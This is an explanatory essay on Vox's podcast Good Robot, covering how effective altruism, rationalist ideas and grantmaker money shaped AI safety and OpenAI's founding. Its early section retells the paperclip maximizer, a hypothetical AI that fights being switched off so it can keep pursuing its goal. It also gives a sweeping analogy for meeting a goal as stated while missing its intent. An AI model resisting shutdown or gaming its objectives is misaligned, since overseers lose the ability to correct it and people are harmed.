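# Julia Longoria's Good Robot on effective altruism, money and the growth of AI safety

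## The series and Kelsey Piper's role as guide

*Good Robot* is a four-part podcast series about artificial intelligence (AI) and the people whose ideas have shaped it. Vox, an American news site, released it in March 2025. The host, Julia Longoria, sets out to learn how some people came to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, and whether she should be afraid too. Part of the answer is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to direct money and work to where they do the most good. Some of its richest donors took up AI safety as a cause, and some of its ideas reached the companies that build AI.

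Two teams at Vox made the series. One was *Unexplainable*, a podcast about open questions in science. The other was Future Perfect, a section of the site that opened in 2018 with effective altruism as its inspiration. Longoria came to Vox from narrative radio: WNYC, New York's public radio station, lists *More Perfect* and *The Atlantic*'s *The Experiment* among the programmes she has hosted. When Vox (2025) announced *Good Robot*, it also made her a permanent co-host of *Unexplainable*. By Vox's account she spent a year on the subject. The episodes appeared over eleven days, and the listing for Vox's *Unexplainable* describes them roughly like this:

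1. *The magic intelligence in the sky* (12 March): one thinker's early alarm about AI, and why billionaires worry about paper clips.
2. *Everything is not awesome* (15 March): the harm that AI already does, and who is responsible for it.
3. *Let's fix everything* (19 March): a parable about a drowning child, the moral movement it set off, and whether building AI is the way to do the most good.
4. *Who, me?* (22 March): what people can do as the world fills up with robots.

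### The communities in the story

The rationalists are the community that grew up around the blog writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and his site LessWrong. They try to think better about anything, and LessWrong has posts on child rearing, religion and the psychology of bias. Many of them are programmers, and Kelsey Piper, the Future Perfect writer who acts as Longoria's guide, says they saw the brain as a system with bugs. By learning what the bugs are and correcting for them, she explains, you get better at whatever you set out to do. She says this in the first episode, which The TED AI Show ran again a month later as *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025).

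Effective altruism starts from a different question, which is how to do the most good. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking shortens a standard definition to using evidence or reason "to do the most good possible", which requires no interest in AI or in the flaws of human reasoning. Effective altruists give to malaria charities, campaign against factory farms, and work on existential risks, which are risks that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Someone can be an effective altruist without being a rationalist, or the reverse, but many people, including Piper, belong to both communities. The two overlap most visibly in their worry about AI. Hostile writers tend to treat them as one. Silverman (2025), in *A Losing “Argument”*, an opinion piece for *The Nation*, calls effective altruism "a rationalist cult", though two philosophers, Will MacAskill and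 Toby Ord, started it, and its early causes were mostly about global poverty.

AI safety is the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from causing catastrophe, especially through loss of human control. People from both communities work in it. The series uses "AI ethicists" for researchers who put present harms first, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour, and who think talk of extinction draws attention and money away from those harms. The second episode is largely about these researchers.

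Longoria's first episode is entirely about rationalists, and nobody in it uses the words "effective altruism". Listeners therefore meet Piper as a former teenage fan of a blog rather than as a member of the movement that the third episode covers.

### A "normie" at LessOnline

Longoria calls herself a "normie", slang for an ordinary person outside a subculture. She says she had been avoiding the subject of AI, felt it was beyond her, and knew nothing about how to build a robot. The pose is partly comic, but it lets her ask elementary questions and say when the answers haven't helped her understand.

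Longoria's first stop was LessOnline, a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer of 2024 for hundreds of rationalists, many of whom had known one another mainly through blogs. She spent three days walking around it with a microphone. The people she met repeatedly explained the danger of AI with a story called the paperclip maximizer. In the story, someone gives a superintelligent machine the job of making paper clips. The machine understands love and art, but its only goal is to make paper clips. It fights anyone who tries to switch it off, because that would stop it from making more, and it eventually turns the galaxy into paper clips. The story is deliberately absurd and is meant to show that a machine can be intelligent without having good intentions. Several people told Longoria that it had helped convince them of the danger.

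The first comparison did not convince Longoria. She asked how such a thing could happen in practice and was told that a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one by means the losers could not have foreseen. She concedes that comparisons like this may be the only way to describe a threat from a technology at such an early stage. On the third day she worked up the nerve to approach Yudkowsky, who was wearing a sparkly gold hat. He told her that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, everyone will die. In the exchange she broadcast, he does not explain how he reached that conclusion.

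So Longoria went to Piper's house nearby and asked her to explain Yudkowsky's case without thought experiments. Piper reduced it to two claims, that people will probably manage to build AI smarter than humans, and that getting it right is extraordinarily hard. The second half of the episode depends on that division, which Longoria uses to explain how a warning about AI could end up encouraging people to build it.

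The example that finally made sense to Longoria came from the writer Brian Christian, who is outside the community. A small girl sweeps a dirty floor and her father praises her, so she tips the dirt back out and sweeps it up again to earn more praise. Like the paper clip example, the story shows that a learner can meet a goal as stated and miss what the person who set it wanted, but it doesn't require superintelligence. Longoria still ends the episode unpersuaded about the apocalypse. She wants to know what is happening now, including what OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is doing with her voice.

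A host who disclaims all expertise can report that an explanation didn't satisfy her, but she is poorly placed to judge whether a clear explanation is also fair. Much therefore depends on who does the explaining.

### Kelsey Piper

Piper found the rationalists in 2010, when she was 15 and, in her words, a "bored academic over-performer" who read Harry Potter fan fiction. One of the most popular pieces was Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry grows up with kind, bookish guardians who teach him science, and decides to fix everything wrong with the world. Yudkowsky openly hoped the story would draw readers to his blog, and it drew Piper. She tried to interest her friends in what she found there and later moved to the Bay Area, as many other readers did. At the time of the interview, she shared a house with several people who used to post on LessWrong.

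The episode leaves out the next part of her life, which concerns effective altruism. In *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, an interview for the movement's careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2019) introduce her as a former head of the effective altruism group at Stanford University. She had also run the writing team at a technology company, Triplebyte, and kept a blog called The Unit of Caring. She told Wiblin that she joined Future Perfect at its launch in October 2018 "for EA reasons", because she thought it was one of the best ways she could improve the world. Her subjects there included factory farming, AI, dangerous biological research and how governments fund science. She has explained the movement to outsiders before, including on the Manhattan Institute's *Effective Altruism with Kelsey Piper*.

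Piper told Wiblin frankly that she hoped coverage of AI might change how family and friends react when a bright young person decides to work on AI safety. She wanted them to say it sounded important, rather than think of an apocalypse cult from Silicon Valley. That is a reasonable hope for a journalist if the danger is real, but it is also a hope to persuade. An episode that introduces a general audience to the case for worrying about AI, with Piper as interpreter, serves that hope rather well.

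Piper's differences from Yudkowsky are less clear than her role in the series might suggest. She does not flatly predict, as he does, that everyone will die, and she gives no odds. She sympathises with his decision to warn people, saying that anyone convinced of the danger would want to do the same. But she thinks it was "kind of predictable" that many who heard him would conclude only that AI was going to be powerful, and would want some. Some of them invested, which makes her "kind of sad". A second difference may show when Longoria tries the sweeping story on her. According to the episode, Yudkowsky thought the best hope was an AI whose makers understood every decision it made. Piper, with her seven-month-old on her lap, says that she lacks perfect control over her children and would not want it, though she will not simply leave things to chance either. She does not say how much of this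 she would apply to AI.

The two seem fairly close on the underlying danger. In *Future Perfect*, a talk to an effective altruism conference about a year after the section's launch, Piper contrasts two stories about AI. In the simple one, technology companies will do something stupid unless governments regulate them first. In the other, anyone who develops advanced AI, whether a company, a state or a charity, will run into technical problems so hard that even rules that look cautious may not prevent a bad result. She worried that popular journalism might spread the first story when the public needed the second.

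Piper's reporting in May 2024 shows that someone who believes in powerful AI can still be tough on the companies building it. Senior staff were leaving OpenAI, and nobody who had left would talk. On 17 May Piper revealed why. According to the central passage of her story, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, people leaving the company had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising it and could not even acknowledge that the ban existed. If they refused to sign or broke the terms, they stood to lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars. An employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that he had not known about it. Piper's second story, five days later, drew on leaked company papers. Business Insider reported that one of them, dated April 2023, bore Altman's signature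 and gave the company sweeping powers over former employees' equity. Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that Altman did know. The signature does not prove that he had read every clause, but it made his denial much harder to accept.

Her place in the community probably helped. Former employees bound to silence have to trust a reporter a great deal before they hand over documents, and Piper had moved for years among people who cared about AI safety. That closeness is also the main objection to her as a guide. Silverman cites a report that Piper once wrote fiction online with Yudkowsky. If that is true, the episode portrays her as a reader who found his work as a girl but omits that she later collaborated with him. In the first episode, Piper's role is to explain, and the uncomfortable things about the rationalists all come from Longoria's narration, including their bad press over polyamory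 and an old racist remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for which he has apologised.

### Who paid, and what listeners hear about it

The Rockefeller Foundation funded Future Perfect's first year. According to Piper's talk, the grant paid for new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and let Dylan Matthews, the section's founder, stop covering politics. She told Wiblin that the foundation gave very little editorial direction. The grant was not a close fit with the foundation's usual work, and the foundation did not renew it. Other donors, whom Piper could not yet name, took over the funding.

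Grants spared Future Perfect from page-view targets. Without the grants, Piper said in the talk, the section would probably have cut subjects that drew few readers and concentrated on popular ones, such as AI and plant-based meat. Articles on global health had a small, loyal audience. Her account implies that Future Perfect would have written more about AI if it had depended on advertising, which counts against the theory that donors bought its AI coverage.

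Piper also told the conference how she thought a member of a movement could report on it. "I'm an effective altruist," she said, adding that Matthews and Ezra Klein, Vox's co-founder, were too. Future Perfect itself was not an effective altruist project. She compared it to a sports desk, saying that it assumed its readers cared about the most important questions in the world, just as a sports desk assumes its readers care about sport. She said Future Perfect would send donors to GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, for as long as GiveWell deserved it. If GiveWell was found to be buying yachts with the money, she and her colleagues would report that in detail.

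The promise is a good one, and the OpenAI stories suggest that she could be tough on people in her own circle. But in the same talk she cited, as evidence that the section did good, about $250,000 in donations that GiveWell donors had credited to Vox in 2018. She also asked effective altruists to write to her when an article on a delicate subject such as AI seemed likely to cause problems. Few football writers, even those who love the game, ask clubs which stories would harm it.

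Piper said Future Perfect would probably refuse money from the Centre for Effective Altruism and from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Taking it, she said, would interfere with the sense among readers, "and possibly us", that the writers could say what they thought. Three years later, in August 2022, Vox accepted a grant for a 2023 Future Perfect reporting project from the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the movement's best-known donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the project was paused. Vox disclosed this in a note to a podcast episode about effective altruism after the crash. Given Piper's concern for readers' confidence, it is hard to see why Bankman-Fried's money would have worried them less than Moskovitz's.

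The other tie is to OpenAI. Under the agreement described in OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), ChatGPT's answers draw on Vox, *New York Magazine*, The Verge and Vox Media's other titles, with credit and links, and the two companies develop products together. The companies announced the deal on 29 May 2024, a week after Piper's second story. The New York Magazine Union (2024) complained that its members first heard of it that day, although they had been trying since March to negotiate rules for the use of AI. Piper's stories came out before the announcement, so they cannot show how freely Vox writers cover OpenAI under the deal. *Good Robot* is better evidence, and it is reassuring. The first episode includes Yudkowsky's view that OpenAI is heading for catastrophe, and Longoria does not soften it.

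She also tells listeners about the deal twice. Near the start she mentions the partnership and admits that she is not sure what it means, and later she remarks that, because of it, OpenAI is probably training its model on the words she is speaking. She introduces Piper as a colleague and makes plain that Piper came up through the rationalist community. The episode, as The TED AI Show ran it, does not cover how Future Perfect began or who funded it. Piper describes the section there only as covering neglected issues that might turn out to be a big deal, and the credits thank Matthews as its founder. No one has shown that the Bankman-Fried grant paid for *Good Robot*. Still, the series is partly about what effective altruist money did to AI, and a listener would want to know that some of that money had gone to one of the two teams behind the series.

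Piper and Matthews have both since left Vox. In August 2025 Piper joined The Argument, a new liberal magazine whose page *The Team* lists AI first among her subjects. Tani (2025) reported in *The left gets a new publication* that the magazine's investors include Open Philanthropy. Two months after Piper's move, Matthews went to work for Open Philanthropy, according to Roush (2025) in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*. These moves came after the series and are no evidence that the grantmaker was involved in it, but they considerably reduced the distance that Piper had described to the conference in 2019.

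## How saving a drowning child led to worry about AI

The series introduces effective altruism in its third episode, "Let's fix everything". Vox's *Good Robot #3*, the listing for the episode, credits the parable of the drowning child with "a moral revolution" and asks whether building AI is the way to do the most good. The episode's title echoes Piper's fondness as a teenager for a hero who had to fix everything.

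The reasoning that connects a child drowning in a pond to a superintelligent machine was published partly in philosophy papers and partly on the blogs of people who rate charities. It has several steps, and many people accept one step but reject the next.

### The pond

In November 1971 war, a cyclone and long-standing poverty had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. Peter Singer, a young Australian philosopher at Oxford, thought that rich countries could relieve most of the suffering and were choosing not to. Australia, one of the more generous, had given less than a twelfth of the cost of the Sydney Opera House. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, made the complaint into an argument with very few parts:

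1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving money to relief, and much of what they would otherwise buy is not of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give the money.

Singer used the pond example to show that most people already accept the principle about preventing bad things. If he walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though he will get his clothes muddy, because that hardly matters compared with a death.

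Unlike the child in the pond, the people starving in Bengal were far away, and millions of others could help them. Singer thought neither difference changed the duty to help, because a distant death is just as bad and a bystander must still rescue the child when others do nothing. If he is right, donating to famine relief is no more generous than rescuing the child. Both are what a decent person does, and spending the money on clothes to look well dressed is wrong.

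Many readers stop following the argument when they see how much it would require them to give. Singer preferred a version in which people should give until giving more would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Someone who rescues a child from a pond can then go home, but there is always another famine. Singer also offered a milder version, which excuses anyone who would have to give up something morally significant, and effective altruists have mostly settled for less than that. Giving What We Can, which MacAskill and Ord started in 2009, asks its members for 10% of their income. Its page on the essay, *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, credits Singer with inspiring the modern effective giving movement.

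Singer's principle asked people to prevent bad things when they could do so without too great a sacrifice, and expressly did not ask them to promote what is good. TheCollector's *Peter Singer's Famine, Affluence, and Morality* calls the principle act consequentialist, but it is narrower than act consequentialism, which judges every act purely by its results. The difference seems pedantic in a famine, but it becomes important when the people at stake do not exist yet.

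### Which charity?

Singer says little in his essay about where the money should go, except in one passage. Some people objected that famine relief only postpones starvation in a country whose population keeps growing. Singer answered that anyone who believed this should support organisations working on population control instead. Donors still had a duty to give, wherever they thought their money would prevent the most suffering.

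Few people applied numbers to that thought until much later. A critic interviewed in Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) dates the movement's altruism to the 1970s and its number-crunching to the 2000s, which is about right, since GiveWell dates from 2007. GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, worked at a hedge fund and wanted to give away some of their pay, but they found that charities could rarely tell them what a donation achieved.

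The differences turned out to be large. In *New podcast release Will MacAskill*, MacAskill told Singer that the best organisations do hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of times as much good as the average one. For $5,000 a donor can save a child's life, or extend the life of someone in a rich country by perhaps a month. Estimates like this involve guesswork, but researchers base them on things they can count, such as the price of a bed net and the number of deaths in trials with and without nets, and can correct the estimates when new evidence appears.

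Robinson, who conducts the *Current Affairs* interview, sees in this reasoning a heavily quantitative utilitarianism, the view that people should always maximise the total of good over bad. Comparing charities doesn't require that view. Singer's more modest principle is enough, because a donor who has already decided to give $5,000 gives up nothing more by sending it where it saves a child. Someone who applies the same comparison to everything else in life, starting with a career, is maximising.

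"Earning to give" means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Someone who gives away $100,000 a year would save 20 lives a year at MacAskill's price. A charity worker may well achieve less, because someone almost as good would have taken her job if she hadn't, whereas a banker's replacement would probably have kept the money. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* describes a couple in Boston who pledged half their income every year and reported living on $15,000 of a combined $245,000. It also describes Sam Bankman-Fried, for whom the ideal sum was billions. The article contrasts them with the poor widow in the Gospels, whose few pennies Jesus praised above the larger gifts of the rich. The contrast is real, because a movement that measures gifts by what they achieve will rank the widow's last.

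Earning to give made effective altruism famous, but it soon stopped being the standard advice. In 2015 MacAskill wrote for 80,000 Hours that only a small proportion of people should do it for the long term, because many good causes needed able people more than they needed money. AI safety was one of those causes.

### People who do not exist yet

Long before Yudkowsky warned anyone about AI, he wanted to build it, for reasons similar to Singer's. In the first episode, which The TED AI Show carried, Longoria reads from a post he wrote in 1996, when he was 17. He wrote that he had "had it" with dictatorships, world hunger and a planet on which 150,000 people died every day. He thought a superintelligent machine could end all of it, so each day of delay meant another 150,000 deaths, and the way to do the most good was to build the machine quickly. He dropped the plan at about 20, when his own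 research convinced him that such a machine would almost certainly go wrong.

A few years later Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, did the same kind of calculation on a larger scale. He estimated that if humanity will one day settle other star systems, the nearby galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay loses about a hundred trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless argued that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a decade's delay wastes a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. If the settled future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. He added that utilitarians "ought to focus all their efforts on" safety.

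Bostrom's paper gives a partial answer to whether building AI is the way to do the most good. It argues that building AI sooner is worth very little compared with avoiding total catastrophe.

Later writers simplified the argument. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that the phrase now usually refers to the cost of extinction, while Bostrom's subtitle was about the cost of delay. In that form, the argument became a main support for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *An animated introduction to longtermism*, the script of a video narrated by Robert Miles, moves in a few sentences from the long record of human progress to "trillions upon trillions" of future people.

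Going from saving a drowning child to preventing extinction for the sake of future people is a bigger step than it looks. Unlike a child who drowns, a person who never comes into existence isn't there to lose anything, and Bostrom himself wrote of "a potential good" that goes unrealised. One can therefore agree with everything Singer wrote about the pond and still think that extinction is bad mainly because it would kill everyone now alive. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. Bostrom thought that people who held them should accept a modified version of his conclusion, since those now living also have much to gain from a safe future if it arrives in time for them.

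### What $10 million buys

Longtermists who prioritise AI have to believe that it is among the likeliest causes of catastrophe for humanity, and that extra money or work would reduce the danger. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, nuclear war at one in a thousand, and asteroids and comets at one in a million. When effective altruists began to write about AI, they expected each new researcher to make more difference in AI safety, where very few people worked, than in a crowded field.

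Effective altruists compare such a cause with bed nets by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The figures below are hypothetical. A donor has $10 million and counts only the 8 billion people alive today.

| Use of $10 million | Lives saved, in expectation |
|---|---|
| Malaria charity, at $5,000 per life | 2,000 |
| Cutting the risk that AI kills everyone by one in a million | 8,000 |
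| Cutting it by one in four million | 2,000 |
| Cutting it by one in a hundred million | 80 |

A $10 million donation to AI safety would save four times as many lives in expectation as the same donation to fighting malaria if it cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million, but only one twenty-fifth as many if the cut were a hundred times smaller. The donor can't run an experiment to find out which estimate is closer to the truth, because human extinction has never happened and would leave nobody to study it. The donation might even increase the risk. If it drew investors into AI, as Piper thinks Yudkowsky's warnings did, and raised the risk by one in a million, it would kill 8,000 people in expectation.

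Counting future people makes the probability seem to matter less. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021) supposed that spending $1 billion well would cut the risk of catastrophe from AI by one in 100,000. On their main estimate of the number of future people, every $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most restricted estimate, a hundred trillion future people, $100 would still do as much good as saving a hundred lives. If the donor in the table used that restricted estimate, AI safety would win even if the risk fell by only one in ten billion.

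Many people who have followed the argument this far start to suspect a trick. Yudkowsky named this suspicion "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. He is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can name enough victims to outweigh it. Someone who simply multiplies the chance by the number of victims will hand over the money. This method favors any story with large enough stakes, so it is a poor guide to giving.

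People who work on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, usually reply that their case is nothing like the mugger's. One in ten is not a tiny probability, and nobody would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing. Each person's contribution may be tiny, but so is that of a single voter or of one engineer working on the safety of a nuclear plant. If spending $100 billion would lower the risk by one percentage point, each $10 million would lower it by one in a million on average, which is the favourable row of the table.

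The reply is persuasive about the danger but much less persuasive about donating to reduce it, because a large risk can be very hard to reduce. The estimate that $100 billion would lower the risk by one percentage point is as much a guess as the estimate it replaces.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

The researcher Ajeya Cotra went from Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* to GiveWell, and from there to work on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, as she told Clearer Thinking in *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022). Others came to worry about AI without Singer's drowning child argument. In the forum thread *Sam Harris on the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried*, one commenter recalls that many people at GiveWell's early meetups were rationalists, and that Karnofsky was soon reading Yudkowsky's blog posts and attending conferences on superintelligence. Some people in the movement worried about AI from its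 early days, though Karnofsky, who would become the field's main grantmaker, did not yet share that worry.

Karnofsky distrusted the multiplication first. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), he argued that a donor should weigh any estimate against what she already knows about how much good charities tend to do. Suppose their effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one unit, and someone claims that a charity achieves *X* units, with a margin of error that is also *X*. The donor's best revised estimate is then *X*/(1 + *X*²). A claim of 1 shrinks to a half, a claim of 10 to about a tenth, and a claim of 100 to about a hundredth, so more extravagant guesses should move her less.

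The result depends on assuming a bell curve, which makes extreme successes almost impossible. If the best charities do thousands of times more good than average ones, as MacAskill says, the distribution has a long tail and big claims deserve to be taken more seriously. Still, Karnofsky had shown why a huge estimate without firm evidence need not settle the choice.

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a post on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to design an AI with a goal that was provably safe to pursue. Karnofsky thought any such machine would be extremely dangerous, because one mistake in the design could be fatal. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works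 out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought a much cleverer program could work the same way. He added that the institute had few impressive achievements or endorsements for a group so sure of its own reasoning, and he rejected the argument that even a small chance of its being right was reason enough to donate.

Yudkowsky replied the next month that people can trust a map program because they know what a good route looks like. He argued that a superintelligent machine's plan might be too complicated for anyone to check, and that carrying it out could be disastrous even if the machine only displayed it.

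By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had made AI risk one of its priorities. In an essay that May on AI risk as a philanthropic opportunity, he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, using the term for AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He also thought that few other donors were paying attention and that useful research could begin at once. That September, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he wrote that his views had changed gradually, largely because of conversations with people who knew the technology. He had also come to think much better of the effective altruists and rationalists who had worried about AI before him.

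He still rejected the mugger's argument, but he had raised his estimate of the probability. A 10% chance within two decades justifies attention without anyone having to multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number. The 10% was a judgement, which he had formed partly in talks with people who were already worried. He also did not take back everything he had written about the institute. Open Philanthropy gave it money later in 2016, but with strong reservations about its research.

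## Where the money went and how the AI companies began

OpenAI was five months old when Karnofsky made the case for AI risk as a cause for Open Philanthropy. In the episode that The TED AI Show carried, Longoria tells the story of the company's founding as a warning that backfired, without mentioning any grantmakers.

### What Musk and Altman heard

Yudkowsky had to convince people that superintelligence was possible before his warning not to build it yet would matter. Piper recalls that in 2010 he was getting nowhere with either argument, because AI "may as well be a century away". Then Elon Musk and Sam Altman came to believe that superintelligence was possible but, in Longoria's words, "missed the part about how you're not supposed to build it yet". They founded OpenAI with a group of researchers in December 2015.

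Longoria's evidence about Musk is a tweet and a joke. The tweet, from 2014, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The joke, a pun on an obscure thought experiment from LessWrong, brought Musk together with the musician Grimes. Longoria infers that he read the blog, and then states as a fact that he read the paperclip story. But he and Grimes met over the pun in 2018, more than two years after OpenAI's founding, so it is weak evidence of what he had read by 2015. The tweet is better evidence, but its opening words, which Longoria leaves out, recommend *Superintelligence*, a new book by Bostrom rather than Yudkowsky. Bostrom discusses paper clips there and draws on Yudkowsky's work, so Musk may well have got the idea at second hand.

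Altman's testimony is more direct. In February 2023 he tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He also wrote that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start openai", according to the text reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), and suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The praise was rather cruel, since Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI is heading for catastrophe, and it came seven years after the decision it describes. Longoria turns Altman's remark into the claim that Yudkowsky was the company's "original inspiration", which is more than Altman said.

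The same tweet credits Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind, a London AI company, raise money. Longoria doesn't mention this, and it may have mattered more. According to a profile in DT Next, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders in 2010 to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who backed them. Google bought the company in 2014. A year later, Altman cited fear of Google to Musk as the reason for starting a rival.

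### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with some sort of nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The following month he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and suggested five people to govern the project. One of them was Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy would later spend on AI risk, but he did not end up on OpenAI's board. The emails became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

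Early in 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His concern, according to NonZero Newsletter, was that a machine that could survive and improve itself without people might choose to discard them. In the same blog post, he looked forward to people uploading their minds and living forever in computers. He had considered not building such a machine, but decided that somebody else would build it. That is a serious argument, but anyone who joins a race can make it, and it justified what an ambitious investor probably wanted to do anyway.

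Musk gave a more personal account of OpenAI's founding. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his April 2026 testimony that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life of the future. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult. In testimony quoted in Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he then said the opposite of Google would be "an open-source nonprofit."

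There are reasons to be cautious about this. Musk was seeking more than $150 billion on the claim that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit, so a high-minded origin suited his case. He also dated the quarrel to 2015, while his biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. But other evidence also points to the rivalry with Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes pretrial evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook. In a 2018 email quoted in Fortune (2024), Musk was still judging OpenAI's prospects by whether it could "hold a candle to Google".

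High purpose and personal ambition were already hard to separate early on. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) recounts that by 2017, OpenAI executives worried that Musk "could become a dictator" and told him so. The jury in Musk v. Altman found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and did not settle whose account of the mission was right.

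Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's ideas help to explain why Sam Altman and Elon Musk thought superintelligence deserved a Manhattan Project. The two men's concern about Google explains much better why they started OpenAI in 2015 and made it a nonprofit. Longoria covers Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's influence well but leaves out most of the part about Google.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI began without effective altruist money. Fifteen months later, in March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week.

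Open Philanthropy (2017) was unusually frank about its reasons. It expected the partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money itself. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk, so a funder concerned about safety should be involved in its decisions. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect, which applied the movement's expected-value reasoning to a company.

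OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. So Open Philanthropy, which feared AI, was helping to pay for faster progress in it, in the hope of influencing the people who made it.

The grant page also discloses personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations of their kind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It was right about both, but disclosing the conflict of interest did not remove it, and readers might have liked to hear more from advisers who did not work at OpenAI,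 which received the grant.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant made up roughly a fifth of the donations to OpenAI. In a post about its quarrel with Musk, OpenAI (2024) puts those donations at less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. A court filing described in PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* lists the gifts from donors other than Musk between 2016 and 2020. The second largest was about $20 million from Newell, who runs the games company Valve. Open Philanthropy's grant was the largest if the filing counts it as one gift.

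It also came at a good moment. Musk stopped his regular donations in 2017, and in 2018 OpenAI raised just under $50 million against a target of $100 million, according to the trial blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The blog lists Good Ventures (the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna) and Alameda Research (Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm) among that year's major donors.

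The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI had other backers and benefited mainly from the endorsement of a respected AI safety funder, not from the money. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His argument is hard to test, but it fits Open Philanthropy's statement that the partnership mattered more than the funds.

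Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk had started small and remained lumpy, because one large grant could dominate a year:

- In 2015 it gave about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk.
- In 2016 its largest AI grant was $5.6 million for a new research centre at Berkeley.
- In 2017 came the $30 million for OpenAI.
- In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a centre for security and technology policy at Georgetown University.

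By the end of 2022 its grants in the area came to roughly $300 million.

### When donations ran out

Four months after the grant, OpenAI's leaders were already considering costs too large for any grantmaker to meet. An email of July 2017, later published by OpenAI (2024), sets out a plan to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. Buying them would cost up to $12 million, more than a year's instalment from Open Philanthropy, and running them would cost another $5–6 million over the next year. OpenAI's leaders also believed that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. After the trial, O'Brien (2026) observed in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that Musk and Altman agreed at least on the need for huge sums.

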